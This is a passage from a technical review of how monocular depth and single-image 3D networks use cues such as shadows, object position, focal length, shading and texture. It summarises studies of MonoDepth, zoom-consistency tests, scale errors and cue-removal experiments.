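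The first test altered the colours of whole KITTI images to find out what visual information MonoDepth needed. Its average error was 12.4 percent of the true distance on the original images, 13.0 percent in greyscale and 12.8 percent with false colours that kept the original brightness. Painting each object in the average colour of its class removed all texture and raised the error to 24.4 percent. The error was lower, at 19.2 percent, when the flat colours were unrealistic. Hue therefore had little effect, and differences in brightness within objects or between neighbouring regions mattered more.

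MonoDepth detected triangles pasted onto the road, both plain black ones and ones covered in car texture, and its distance estimates seemed to depend on where their lowest point was. When the interior of a car was removed, the network still detected the car and filled in most of the missing area. When the lower edge was also removed, the two sides of the car appeared in the depth map as separate thin objects.

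A further test varied the brightness and thickness of that lower edge over 60 street backgrounds. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick gave an estimate that was, on average, within 10 percent of the one for a realistic shape. A black edge worked better than one with realistic texture. A white edge did not work, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so a dark lower edge reliably indicates a car in those images. When van Dijk and de Croon added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, both appeared in the depth map, though the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors.

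MonoDepth relies most plainly on a shortcut when it detects objects. A shadow doesn't reliably indicate that something is solid, and a pale object without a dark base can disappear into the road. However, the fridge and the dog are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often this would happen in traffic. The obstacle recognition experiments also cover only MonoDepth.

A network that relied on an object's lower edge would make a different error with objects off the ground. If a load sticks out of a lorry 9.9 metres away, with its underside 0.825 metres above the road (half the height of the camera), the underside appears 60 pixels below the horizon, where the wheels of the car in the example meet the road. A network that took the underside to be touching the road would estimate 19.8 metres, twice the true distance. Van Dijk and de Croon did not run this test.

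### Which pixels the networks need

Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, approached the same question by looking for the parts of a picture that a depth network needs. This is called pixel attribution. They trained a second network to produce a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that hides as much of the image I as possible while keeping the output of the depth network N nearly unchanged. The mask network minimises

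difference between N(I) and N(I × M) + λ × (average value of M)

where a larger λ forces it to hide more of the picture. On indoor photographs, one network's error rose from 0.555 with the full image to 0.758 with the 36 percent of pixels kept at the setting Hu and colleagues chose for their analysis. That is an increase of more than a third, so the hidden pixels were less important but not useless.

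For networks trained on KITTI, the masks always kept the region around the vanishing point, where the road edges converge. In one image, the mask kept a guard rail but dropped the white line on the road, although both have strong edges. The masks tended to keep the interiors of small objects as well as their outlines.

The vanishing point helps locate the horizon, so its importance fits the partial correction for pitch. Hu and colleagues also suggest that training may push a network to attend to distant regions, whatever their geometric value, because distant points produce large errors in metres. Both explanations are consistent with the masks.

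Hu and colleagues conjecture from the retained interiors that the networks recognise objects and use their sizes to estimate distance. The pasted-car results seem to contradict this, but the two studies measured different things and examined different networks. A mask shows that removing certain pixels changes the output, but not what the network computes from them. The pixels inside a car's outline could help the network identify it as an obstacle or fill in its shape, and Hu and colleagues note that the pressure to keep few pixels may itself favour such regions. The pasted cars are better evidence on whether apparent size affects estimated distance, because they change size but not position.

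### Later tests on driving scenes

No one appears to have published a repeat of the pasted-car test on current depth networks, or a version with objects raised off the ground. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with controlled changes to objects and cameras, which could support similar tests. The studies closest to a replication vary the camera and examine how the errors change.

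In *GenDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023) trained a network of the same general type as MonoDepth on images from the driving simulator CARLA, all taken with one virtual camera. They then changed one camera setting at a time. For example, if the camera is lowered from 1.5 to 1.2 metres, a network that relies on an object's position on the ground would overestimate distances by 25 percent, while one that relies on its size would be unaffected. They also tilted the camera by 10 degrees, which moves the horizon by about 100 pixels, far more than the KITTI crops do.

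Object outlines in the depth maps remained good, but the estimated distances of the road and the objects on it became much worse. Koledić and colleagues conclude that the failure of a learned position rule predicts most of the loss of accuracy. They infer that the network also used cues they could not identify, because some errors didn't fit this rule. Increasing only the horizontal focal length makes every car look about a third wider without changing its height or vertical position in the image. This did not make the depth estimates worse, so the network probably wasn't using the width of cars to judge their distance.

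Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, tested larger changes in camera height, also in CARLA, on 3D object detectors, which output a box with a position and size for each vehicle instead of a full depth map. The detector GUP Net, trained on images from a camera at passenger-car height, had a mean depth error of 0.03 metres at that height. It overestimated depth by an average of 0.53 metres when the camera was 0.70 metres lower, and underestimated it by an average of 0.63 metres when the camera was 0.76 metres higher.

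A fixed position rule would produce errors in these directions, but much larger ones. If the original camera were 1.65 metres up, raising it by 0.76 metres would cut the rule's estimate of an object's distance from 20 metres to 13.7. GUP Net's average shift of 0.63 metres suggests that it relies on position much less than the four older networks do, although averages can hide large errors of opposite sign. Raising the camera still cut its score for placing boxes accurately from 53.8 to 7.2 percent. Replacing its depth estimates with the true depths raised the score to 39.0 percent, a larger gain than from correcting any other single property of the boxes that Kumar and colleagues tried.

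They also trained a version that calculates distance from each vehicle's estimated contact point and the actual camera height. It erred in the opposite direction, on average overestimating distance by 0.55 metres with the raised camera and underestimating it by 0.80 metres with the lowered one. Kumar and colleagues derive this trend mathematically, but only by dropping a term that would otherwise cancel the error. With the correct contact point and camera height, the formula gives the true distance at any height. A more likely cause is that the detector's estimated contact points shifted too little when the camera moved, much as MonoDepth's horizon did.

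*GVDepth* compares ways of building camera settings into a network. A plain version predicts distance directly. The size version scales its output by the focal length, so a learned link between apparent size and distance still holds with another lens. The position version predicts where the ground below each point lies in the picture, then converts that position to a distance using the camera's height, pitch and focal length. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of true distance, after training on KITTI alone.

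| Tested on | Plain | Size version | Position version |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| DrivingStereo | 25.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Waymo | 31.6 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| Argoverse | 46.3 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| DDAD | 16.1 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

The three versions are almost equally accurate on KITTI, so KITTI scores don't show which would stay accurate with a different camera. The plain version is the least accurate on every other dataset, and which of the other two is more accurate varies. The size version does especially badly on Waymo, whose cameras are mounted much higher. This comparison is weaker evidence about cues than the test with pasted cars, because the size version can also use an object's position in the picture.

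*Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent networks for sensitivity to roll by rotating images from five datasets, including KITTI, and averaging the results. With rotations up to 15 degrees, Depth Anything V2's error rose from 9.6 to 10.9 percent of true distance, and the error of Marigold, which builds on an image generator, rose from 13.0 to 14.6 percent. With rotations up to 90 degrees, the errors reached 12.7 and 20.0 percent. Both networks are therefore still sensitive to roll, but an overall error cannot show whether they underestimate the angle as the four older networks did.

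## Do metric depth models take account of the camera?

The early driving networks learned from one car's camera, so they could treat its focal length as a constant. Newer metric depth networks train on pictures from many cameras and estimate distances in metres for any of them. They need the focal length to do this, because a car 1.5 metres high that spans 54.5 pixels is 19.8 metres away if the focal length is 720 pixels and 39.6 metres away if it is 1,440. Noor and Arifin used digital zoom to measure how well networks account for focal length. Networks that receive the correct focal length correct for the zoom almost perfectly. Those that estimate it from the picture correct for roughly two thirds of the zoom, and those that work from pixels alone correct for much less.

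### What a digital zoom changes

A digital zoom by a factor s crops a photograph to the central 1/s of its width and height, then enlarges the crop to full size. This has the same effect as multiplying the focal length by s and leaves the true distances unchanged, so the test needs no measured depths.

Noor and Arifin summarise a network's response with two exponents, which they fit to each image over zooms of up to 3:

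depth after zoom / depth before zoom ≈ s^(−α)

estimated focal length after zoom / before zoom ≈ s^β

The correct values are α = 0 and β = 1. A network with α = 1 halves every distance when the picture is enlarged twofold, as if the camera had moved closer. β applies only to networks that estimate the focal length. A single exponent is an approximation, because some networks are more accurate for small zooms than for large ones. For Depth Pro, which estimates the focal length, α is 0.10 for zooms up to 1.5 and 0.32 for zooms of 2 or more.

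The two exponents are linked if a network judges distance by apparent size. Suppose it takes an object to be L metres wide, sees it span ℓ pixels and estimates the focal length as f̂. It then places the object at

Z = f̂L/ℓ

A zoom multiplies ℓ by s and the estimated focal length f̂ by s^β, so the estimated distance changes by a factor of s^(β−1). By definition this factor is also s^(−α), so α + β = 1. With β = 0.65, a twofold zoom multiplies f̂ by 1.57 instead of 2, and the estimated distance to a car at 19.8 metres drops to 15.5 metres. If the network uses a fixed focal length, β is 0, α is 1 and the estimate drops to 9.9 metres.

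### Why size cannot reveal a zoom

A person looking at a zoomed photograph may notice that something is odd about it, but the sizes of objects give no sign of it. The projection formula for the longer lens can be rearranged:

x = (sf)X/Z = fX/(Z/s)

The right-hand side describes the original lens and a point at distance Z/s. A zoomed photograph therefore matches, pixel for pixel, an unzoomed photograph of a scene squashed by a factor of s along the viewing direction, with widths and heights unchanged. At s = 2, a 4.5-metre-long car seen from behind becomes 2.25 metres long and stands at half its true distance.

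A network can use shape in depth to choose between interpretations that otherwise fit the image equally well. It could have learned that cars are about two and a half times as long as they are wide, that the corners of buildings are usually right angles, or how quickly parallel lines should converge. If the two walls of a square corner recede from the camera at 45 degrees on either side, halving the scene's depth widens the angle between them from 90 to 127 degrees. A network that has learned that corners are usually square could use this to infer that the lens is longer and the scene deeper.

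None of this helps with a flat wall that faces the camera squarely, because the wall is still flat when squashed. Recognising an object on it doesn't help either. If a door 2 metres high spans 400 pixels, the wall is 3.6 metres away with a focal length of 720 pixels and 7.2 metres away with 1,440, and both pictures are the same. No network can pass the zoom test on such scenes without being given the focal length, so networks without camera data cannot reach the ideal α of 0 on every image.

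### Results for three groups of networks

Noor and Arifin used 800 images, 200 from each of KITTI, NYUv2 (indoor scenes), and the indoor and outdoor parts of DIODE (laser-scanned scenes). They enlarged each image by factors of 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3. The last column of the table uses each network's median exponent to estimate the depth it would predict, after a twofold zoom, for a point it originally placed at 20 metres.

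| Network | Source of the focal length | α | β | Estimate after 2× zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 Small | None, pixels only | 0.95 | – | 10.4 m |
| Depth Anything V2 Base | None, pixels only | 0.85 | – | 11.1 m |
| ZoeDepth | None, pixels only | 0.61 | – | 13.1 m |
| MoGe-2 Small | Estimated from the picture | 0.36 | 0.56 | 15.6 m |
| UniDepthV2 Small | Estimated from the picture | 0.34 | 0.45 | 15.8 m |
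| Depth Pro | Estimated from the picture | 0.31 | 0.65 | 16.1 m |
| Metric3D v2 Small | Supplied, correct | −0.07 | – | 21.0 m |
| Metric3D v2 Small | Supplied, outdated | 0.93 | – | 10.5 m |

In one KITTI street scene, Depth Anything V2 Small estimated the distance to the middle of the scene as 28.5 metres in the original photograph and 7.8 metres after a threefold zoom. The laser scanner measured 21.3 metres. Across all the images, the same zoom raised the model's typical error on the same points from 34 to 65 percent of the true distance.

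The two rows for Metric3D v2 come from the same network and the same pictures, but in the second run the network received the focal length of the original, uncropped photograph. This can happen when someone crops a picture in a phone's gallery and the file keeps the old focal length. The network converts its output to metres by multiplying by the focal length it receives, so an outdated value makes the result too small by a factor of s, which adds exactly 1 to α. A network that uses camera data can therefore do as badly as one that ignores them if the data are wrong.

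Larger networks do somewhat better, but access to the correct focal length makes far more difference than size. On a shared set of 151 images, α fell from 0.87 for the smallest Depth Anything V2 to 0.72 for the largest. UniK3D, which estimates the camera, came closest to passing without camera data, with an α of 0.17 on those images. But DA3-Nested, from the Depth Anything 3 family, had an α of 0.56 on its own sample, although it was the largest network in the study at 1.69 billion parameters.

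Noor and Arifin interpret an α near 1 as evidence that a network estimates distance mainly from apparent size. The zoom alone doesn't establish this, because it also multiplies the gap between an object's ground contact point and the horizon by s. The position formula with a fixed focal length therefore also gives α = 1, and van Dijk and de Croon's four driving networks, which did not use size, could fail the zoom test in the same way. Off-centre crops narrow the possibilities a little. They move objects to different rows, so a rule tied to fixed rows would give very different exponents for upper and lower crops. On a sample of KITTI and NYUv2 images, off-centre crops gave exponents of the same order as central crops. The networks may be responding to the extent of objects, to gaps below the horizon or to the spacing of surface patterns, all of which a zoom enlarges together.

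The zoom seems to shift the scale of the whole scene, not just that of the objects the network recognises. For Depth Anything V2 Small, the median α was 1.07 on people, cars, furniture and similar objects, and 1.01 on walls, floors and roads.

Noor and Arifin state that AI agents based on Claude and ChatGPT wrote and ran the experiment code with limited direction, and that the two researchers checked the code and results. The law behind the test is simple to verify, but an independent repetition would increase confidence in the numbers.

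### Supplying the true camera

In networks that estimate the focal length, the zoom error could come from that estimate or from the rest of the network. The two sources are easy to separate in Depth Pro and DA3-Nested, because both calculate metres by multiplying their focal estimate by an output that doesn't depend on it. When Noor and Arifin replaced the estimate with the true focal length of the zoomed picture, α fell from 0.31 to −0.03 in Depth Pro and from 0.56 to −0.04 in DA3-Nested. The zoom error in both networks therefore comes from the focal estimate.

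This result also changes the meaning of the relation α + β = 1. In a network built this way, the sum always equals 1 plus the α measured with the true focal length, so it is near 1 whenever the rest of the network handles the zoom correctly. Depth Pro's median sum of 0.97 would otherwise suggest judging by size, but here it is not separate evidence about the cues that Depth Pro uses.

MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2 use the camera in more complicated ways, so Noor and Arifin ran them again with the true camera as an input. α fell from 0.36 to −0.08 for MoGe-2 and from 0.34 to 0.13 for UniDepthV2.

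A correct focal length does not always improve estimates on ordinary, unzoomed photographs. It reduced the typical error in overall scale for MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2, but increased it from a factor of 1.15 to 1.21 for Depth Pro and from 1.10 to 1.36 for DA3-Nested, mainly because of the DIODE images. The depth output of the latter two networks seems to fit their own focal estimates, even when those are wrong, so a user who replaces the estimate with the value recorded in the image file may get worse distances. *IntriAdapt* (2026) instead uses a known camera to adjust a network's output at test time, without any measured depths, to reduce the mismatch between the viewing rays implied by the output and those defined by the camera.

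### Lost surroundings, enlargement and blur

A digital zoom cuts off the outer part of a picture, enlarges what is left and makes it less sharp. Noor and Arifin tested these changes separately. To remove only the outer part, they covered it with a plain colour and left the middle at its original place and size. Comparing this version with the zoomed one isolates the effect of enlargement. They also shrank whole pictures to half size on a plain background, which should leave estimated distances unchanged if a network accounts for the camera. The table gives the factor by which estimated depth changed, which should be 1 in every case.

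| Network | Full 2× zoom | Surroundings removed | Content enlarged 2× | Whole picture shrunk 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 Small | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| ZoeDepth | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| MoGe-2 Small | 0.79 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Depth Pro | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| UniDepthV2 Small | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

Enlargement accounts for nearly all of the change in Depth Anything V2 and ZoeDepth. UniDepthV2 has the same total response as MoGe-2, but its estimates drop when the surroundings disappear and hardly change with enlargement. Two networks with the same zoom exponent can therefore be wrong for different reasons. Pictures on a plain background are also unusual inputs, so part of the response could come from the background itself.

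*DfD-GS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating depth from a single view, also tested networks on progressively narrower crops, down to a fifth of the original width. The accuracy of ordinary depth networks varied much more than that of the paper's own method, which the paper attributes to the loss of context. However, the crops were also enlarged, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of enlargement from that of lost context. Noor and Arifin's results make enlargement the more likely cause for some networks. The paper's method was more stable because it uses the blur of out-of-focus objects, which depends on their distance in metres and is still visible in a small crop.

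Loss of sharpness explains little of the zoom response. Noor and Arifin reduced pictures to half size and enlarged them again, which removes as much detail as a twofold zoom but keeps the same view. No network in the main comparison changed its depth estimates by more than 4.1 percent. File compression does affect Depth Pro: its estimated distances shrank by another 10 percent when Noor and Arifin saved zoomed pictures as JPEG files, as phones do.

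They also compared digital zoom with a real zoom lens, using 50 scenes that other researchers had photographed from a tripod at several focal lengths. Depth Anything V2 Small had an α of 0.76 with both, so its error isn't an artefact of the digital processing. The digital test understated the problem for two networks. With the real lens, α rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for MoGe-2 and from 0.39 to 0.62 for UniDepthV2. Depth Pro passed the test on these scenes, with an α of −0.08 for both kinds of zoom. It also passed on outdoor DIODE images, but its α was 0.46 on NYUv2, so a single average is a poor guide to how it will behave in a particular setting.

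### Focal estimates that stay near the training cameras

All the focal length estimates in the study grew too little under zoom. A threefold zoom should triple the estimate, but the three camera-predicting networks in the main comparison increased it by factors of only 1.63 to 2.05. GeoCalib, a network that estimates only the camera, had a β of 0.60, so the problem also occurs outside depth networks.

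Noor and Arifin's explanation has the same form as the one suggested earlier for MonoDepth's partial correction for pitch. Let τ be the standard deviation of the logarithms of the focal lengths in the training data, and σ that of the error, on the same scale, with which the network reads the focal length from a picture. The best estimate then follows a zoom with

β = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The poorer the evidence in the picture, the closer the estimate stays to the average training camera.

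Undoing this pull towards the average requires no retraining. Noor and Arifin zoom unlabelled photographs to measure a network's β, take the average logarithm μ of its focal estimates on ordinary photographs of the same kind, and then stretch every estimate f̂ away from that average:

log f (corrected) = μ + (log f̂ − μ) / β

For example, if β is 0.70 and the average estimate is 700 pixels, the network estimates 1,137 pixels after a twofold zoom of a picture whose focal length was 700 pixels. The correction changes this estimate to the true value of 1,400. For Depth Pro, the correction lowered α from 0.31 to 0.04 and reduced the typical scale error after a threefold zoom from a factor of 1.60 to 1.43, with almost no loss of accuracy on unzoomed pictures.

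Stretching the estimates also magnifies their random errors by a factor of 1/β. The correction made DA3-Nested, which has a β of only 0.41, consistent under zoom but increased its errors in metres, so consistency alone is a poor measure of success. Noor and Arifin also fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 to give consistent depths across zooms. This reduced α but made the model less accurate on some ordinary photographs.

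There is some direct evidence that the range of cameras in the training data matters. In *FoundationGeo*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that their network did worst on four test collections whose focal lengths, roughly 1,000 to 1,373 pixels, were rare in its training data. They rendered two sets of extra training images using the same scenes and camera paths, one with a fixed focal length of 1,320 pixels and the other with many focal lengths. On DIODE, the network estimated 55.2 percent of points to within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth without the extra images, 63.9 percent with the fixed set and 69.7 percent with the varied set. Averaged over seven collections, the fixed set slightly lowered this share, while the varied set raised it from 79.5 to 80.8 percent. Varying the focal length therefore helped beyond the effect of adding more images, although the average gain was small.

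### Scale errors with a known camera

A correct focal length fixes only the ratio between an object's distance and its real size, so a network can pass the zoom test and still place everything too far away. For example, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, found that a larger version of Metric3D v2, given the true focal length, overestimated depth on DIODE by a nearly constant factor of about 1.5.

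Jiang and colleagues tested 11 recent network designs on 4,406 images from seven collections of everyday scenes, including KITTI, NYUv2 and DIODE. They counted an image as a failure if the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth at fewer than half of the measured points. Seven networks can work with or without the true camera parameters, and supplying them lowered the failure rate of each.

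| Network | Failures without true camera | Failures with true camera |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 44.0% | 31.4% |
| MoGe-3 | 23.8% | 7.7% |
| UniDepthV2 | 21.6% | 14.4% |
| MoGe-2 | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| FoundationGeo | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| UniK3D | 15.0% | 9.8% |
| MetricAnything-PointMap | 11.2% | 9.0% |

Depth Pro improved here, which shows that the harm from using the true focal length in Noor and Arifin's tests depends on the images. MoGe-3's rate of 7.7 percent was the lowest in the audit.

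Most of these failures were errors of scale. Jiang and colleagues multiplied each depth map by the one factor that best fitted the measured depths, and 98.3 percent of the failures then met the criterion. That figure overstates what a practical correction could achieve, because finding the best factor required the measured depths. It also depends partly on the criterion, which allows up to half of the points to be wrong after the correction. When at least 90 percent of the points had to be correct after rescaling, 78.8 percent of the failures had an accurate layout and only the wrong scale. In current networks, recovering a scene's proportions is largely separate from estimating its size.

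Errors in the focal estimate cannot explain all of this. On HAMMER, a set of tabletop scenes, Jiang and colleagues selected images that were hard for other designs. UniK3D failed on 91 percent of these even with the true camera, compared with 27 percent of the remaining HAMMER images. Many of the hard images show an empty table in front of bare walls, with little to judge size by.

In HAMMER, a robot arm filmed the same path twice, with and without objects on the table, which allows a direct test of what objects add. Across 371 pairs of pictures, the 11 networks failed on an average of 49 percent of the pictures without objects and 30 percent of those with objects. Adding objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 networks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pairs come from just six scenes and the objects also add texture and edges.

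The direction of the change makes it less clear that the networks used the objects' known sizes to judge distance. All 11 networks estimated distances about 11 to 19 percent shorter when objects were present. Most had been overestimating, so their estimates improved. But MetricAnything-DepthMap had been underestimating, and its average estimate went from about 7 percent too short to 18 percent too short. If a network used the objects' sizes correctly, its estimates should move towards the true distance whether they had been too long or too short. The results also fit a looser association between cluttered pictures and short distances.

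Printed patterns made depth estimates worse. Jiang and colleagues used recordings of boards about 1 and 2 metres from the camera, some plain and some covered with posters or other printed material. On the four recordings with printed patterns, all 11 networks underestimated depth, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, although they were given the true camera parameters and nearly all recovered the shape of the boards well. A network would make this error if it treated the large lettering on a poster as ordinary print seen close up. But the plain and printed boards appear in separate recordings with different camera movements, so the patterns may not be the only cause. Jiang and colleagues also did not test how the networks arrive at the error.

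*UniMetric* (2026) describes a program that uses familiar size explicitly. It starts from a scene reconstruction of unknown scale and assigns each recognised object a range of plausible heights in metres. Each range limits the possible scale. If a chair is 0.5 units high in the reconstruction and real chairs are 0.8 to 1.1 metres high, one unit must equal 1.6 to 2.2 metres. The program then uses all the limits to choose one scale for the whole scene. This method represents the uncertainty about each object's size separately, whereas a depth network combines it with everything else in one estimate.

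### Landmarks that come out too small

Famous buildings seem to be especially good size references because their dimensions are public. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!*, Xiangli, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such buildings in the output of current networks. From a tourist photograph, MoGe-2 estimated that the Arc de Triomphe was 18.8 metres wide, when it is actually 44.8 metres wide. Its estimate of the height of the people in the foreground was plausible.

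This is an error of layout as well as scale, because no single scale factor can correct both the people and the arch. If MoGe-2 has the right focal length and the right distance for the people, it has placed the arch at 42 percent of its true distance. At that scale, a 1.7-metre adult at the foot of the arch would be about 0.7 metres tall. The network thus gives the nearby people a plausible size but does not apply the same scale to the building behind them.

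A wrong focal length accounts for only a small part of MoGe-2's depth error. Xiangli and colleagues built a test set from scenes and videos they had kept out of training, taking the scale from map locations or from the known spacing of stereo cameras. MoGe-2's average depth error was 37.2 percent with its own focal estimate and 35.1 percent with the true camera. They attribute the error mainly to the training data, because measured depths come mostly from driving scenes and small indoor spaces. Retraining MoGe-2 on about 100,000 images with a wider range of scales, including many landmarks, reduced the error to 26.5 percent, or 26.0 percent with the true camera.

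The retrained network estimated the width of the Arc de Triomphe at 43.4 metres. It also did well on landmarks absent from its training images, estimating 31.4 metres for a part of the Philadelphia Museum of Art that measures 32.4 metres. Its estimate for a desk leg 72 centimetres high fell from 81 to 71.6 centimetres, so retraining did not simply enlarge everything. On standard datasets, though, the share of points with an estimated depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth dropped from 76.8 to 73.4 percent.

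Xiangli and colleagues did not test whether networks recognise a landmark and use its known size. The retrained network may have learned to compare buildings with the people and windows in view, or only that monumental façades are usually large and far away. Photographing a half-size replica from half the distance, with people or other objects of normal size beside it, would distinguish these explanations.

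## Which pictorial cues do depth and shape networks respond to, and do they err as people do?

Besides size, position and focal length, a network could use shading, texture, outlines and perspective, which mostly carry information about the shape of a surface. The most thorough test of these cues uses networks that build a 3D model of an object from one picture. Removing shading worsens their results much more than replacing texture does, but this doesn't show that they calculate shape from light. Depth networks also make some of the same errors as people, though much of that overlap could come from the pictures themselves.

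### An early test of relative size

In *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023) tried to make relative size the only depth cue by rendering 23,800 pictures of black cylinders at various distances on a white background. They tested several versions of the depth networks DenseDepth, Monodepth2 and MiDaS. On average, about 77 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, and three versions of MiDaS reached about 85 percent. DenseDepth did well when trained on the indoor photographs of NYUv2 but was among the worst when trained on KITTI, so the response to the cue depended on the training pictures.

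Arampatzakis and colleagues call the study preliminary, and its scoring was lenient. They first rescaled each depth map and added a constant, choosing both numbers to give the best fit. In a scene with two cylinders, this adjustment can match both distances whenever the network gives the cylinders different values. The cue is valid only if the cylinders are the same size, and nothing in the pictures shows whether they are.

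### Removing cues from 3D generators

In *Cue3D*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered one cue at a time and measured how much worse seven 3D generators performed. Two of these, OpenLRM and SF3D, are regression networks, which output a shape in a single pass. LGM, CRM and InstantMesh are multi-view networks, which generate pictures of the object from other sides and then combine them. Trellis and Hunyuan3D-2 are native 3D generators, which produce a compressed description of the shape directly.

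The error is the average distance between the generated and true surfaces, measured from points on each to the nearest point on the other and multiplied by 1,000. Li and colleagues first scaled both objects to the same size and rotated them to match, so the error measures only shape, not size or distance in metres. The table gives results for 500 toy objects and the best networks of each family. The first row shows the error on unaltered pictures, and the other rows show how much each change added to that error.

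| Change to the picture | SF3D | InstantMesh | Hunyuan3D-2 | Trellis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 49.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 |
| Texture replaced by grey, shading kept | +0.8 | −2.3 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Shading removed, texture kept | +15.1 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +9.2 |
| Grey and no shading | +34.6 | +9.9 | +19.5 | +20.8 |
| Outline widened by 60 pixels | +38.1 | +25.6 | +11.7 | +2.1 |
| Another object hides a large part | +31.4 | +31.0 | +14.2 | +21.7 |
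| Perspective removed | +8.1 | +2.2 | +5.6 | +2.1 |
| Edges blurred | +4.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Only edges and outline left | +25.7 | +12.8 | +6.1 | +12.5 |

Changes of a point or two in average error mean little, because the average errors of three networks varied with standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.6 points when Li and colleagues photographed a second set of objects (scanned household items) from other random viewpoints.

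The families differ most clearly in how they respond to the outline. Li and colleagues widened the mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object, without changing the pixels inside the original outline. This added 38 to 49 points to the error of the regression networks and 26 to 34 points to that of the multi-view networks, but only 2 to 12 points to that of the native 3D generators. On the household items, scrambling the pixels within squares 10 pixels wide added 37.5 points to the error for SF3D, 21.5 for Trellis, 12.6 for InstantMesh and 9.7 for Hunyuan3D-2. The three weakest networks, LGM, OpenLRM and CRM, often seem less sensitive to changes, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the networks' errors already being so large that the measure can hardly rise further.

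To test perspective without changing the correct shape, Li and colleagues replaced the ordinary camera with an orthographic one, which shows near and far parts at the same scale. Most networks got worse, but CRM, which was trained on orthographic images, improved by 1.6 points. Sensitivity to perspective therefore seems to depend at least partly on the cameras used in training, as it did for the depth networks tested with zoom.

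Familiar shapes mattered more than most individual cues. Hunyuan3D-2 and Trellis had errors of about 78 on random assemblies of simple solids, roughly double their errors on toys. Part of this increase comes from guessing the hidden back of the object, which the native 3D generators tended to make symmetrical. But the error on the visible side also more than doubled, from 14.9 to 35.5 for Hunyuan3D-2 and from 16.0 to 43.2 for Trellis. A method that worked out the visible surface from shading and perspective would not need to know the kind of object. However, the random shapes may be harder because they contain more fine detail. Li and colleagues therefore also replaced about an eighth of an object's volume with part of another object, which keeps the surfaces ordinary, and Hunyuan3D-2's error still rose by about 20 points.

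### What removal adds to a conflict test

The widened outline is a cue-conflict test, because the outline indicates a fatter object while the shading and texture inside it stay the same. SF3D's large error suggests that it follows the outline, and Trellis mostly doesn't. The test cannot show whether Trellis would do worse without the outline, or whether SF3D could recover the shape from the shading and texture alone.

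Removing two cues separately and then together shows whether a network can use one in place of the other. Replacing texture with grey slightly reduced Hunyuan3D-2's error, while removing shading raised it by 6.2 points. If these effects simply added up, removing both cues would raise the error by about 5.8 points, but it rose by 19.5. The network must therefore get some information from texture when shading is missing. The other three networks in the table show the same pattern.

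This second use of texture need not involve the geometry of texture gradients. A grey object without shading is a flat silhouette, whereas the original colours still show where one part of a toy ends and another begins. The unfamiliar look of the altered pictures can also cause errors. With random textures and no shading, SF3D's error rose by 37.3 points, a larger rise than with plain grey, so an unrelated pattern can increase error more than no pattern.

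### Why a response to shading is not yet geometry

For a matte surface under one distant light, brightness follows

brightness = ρE cos θ

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, E is the strength of the light and θ is the angle between the light's direction and the line perpendicular to the surface. If one patch is half as bright as another that faces the light, it could be tilted by 60 degrees, or it could face the light and have darker paint. A dent lit from below can also look the same as a bump lit from above. Brightness therefore gives the slope of a surface only in combination with the light and the paint.

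A network could respond strongly to shading without inferring geometry from it. It might have learned that a certain pattern of light and dark usually goes with the rounded body of a teapot, an association that would fail if the light came from an unusual direction. Removing shading would raise this network's error too, as it does in *Cue3D*. Geometric inference requires the estimated shape to stay the same when only the light changes, and to change correctly when the surface does.

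Li and colleagues ran a limited version of this test by replacing natural surrounding light with light from a single direction. On the household items, the error rose by 6.1 points for InstantMesh, 5.7 for SF3D, 4.3 for Trellis and 1.0 for Hunyuan3D-2, so Hunyuan3D-2 comes closest to accounting for the light. However, one change of lighting is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether a network would mistake a dent for a bump. A stricter test would be to move one lamp around unfamiliar objects and check each part of the recovered surface.

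### Shading in object recognition

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) argue that people use shading to infer an object's shape, while networks treat it as another surface pattern like texture. They photographed 100 3D models in ten categories from 12 directions and covered them with textures from other objects, so that an elephant might have a butterfly's texture. One version of each picture kept the shading and the attached shadows, which one part of an object casts on another. The other was a flat outline filled with the texture.

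Five image classifiers named the correct shape in 35 percent of the flat pictures and 46 percent of the shaded ones. People's accuracy rose from 87 to 92 percent, but they were told to name the shape, while the networks could answer with either shape or texture. Among the networks' answers that matched the shape or the texture, the share matching shape rose from 56 to 70 percent. Some of the texture preference found in earlier conflict tests with flat outlines may therefore reflect missing shape information.

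On typical views, from the front or side, people scored 95 percent with or without shading. On unusual views, mostly from behind, shading raised their score from 85 to 94 percent. Shading helped the networks more on typical views, where they gained 12 points, than on unusual ones, where they gained 8. Cutler and colleagues reason that people need shading to infer the shape when the outline is ambiguous, while networks benefit most when the shaded picture resembles their training photographs.

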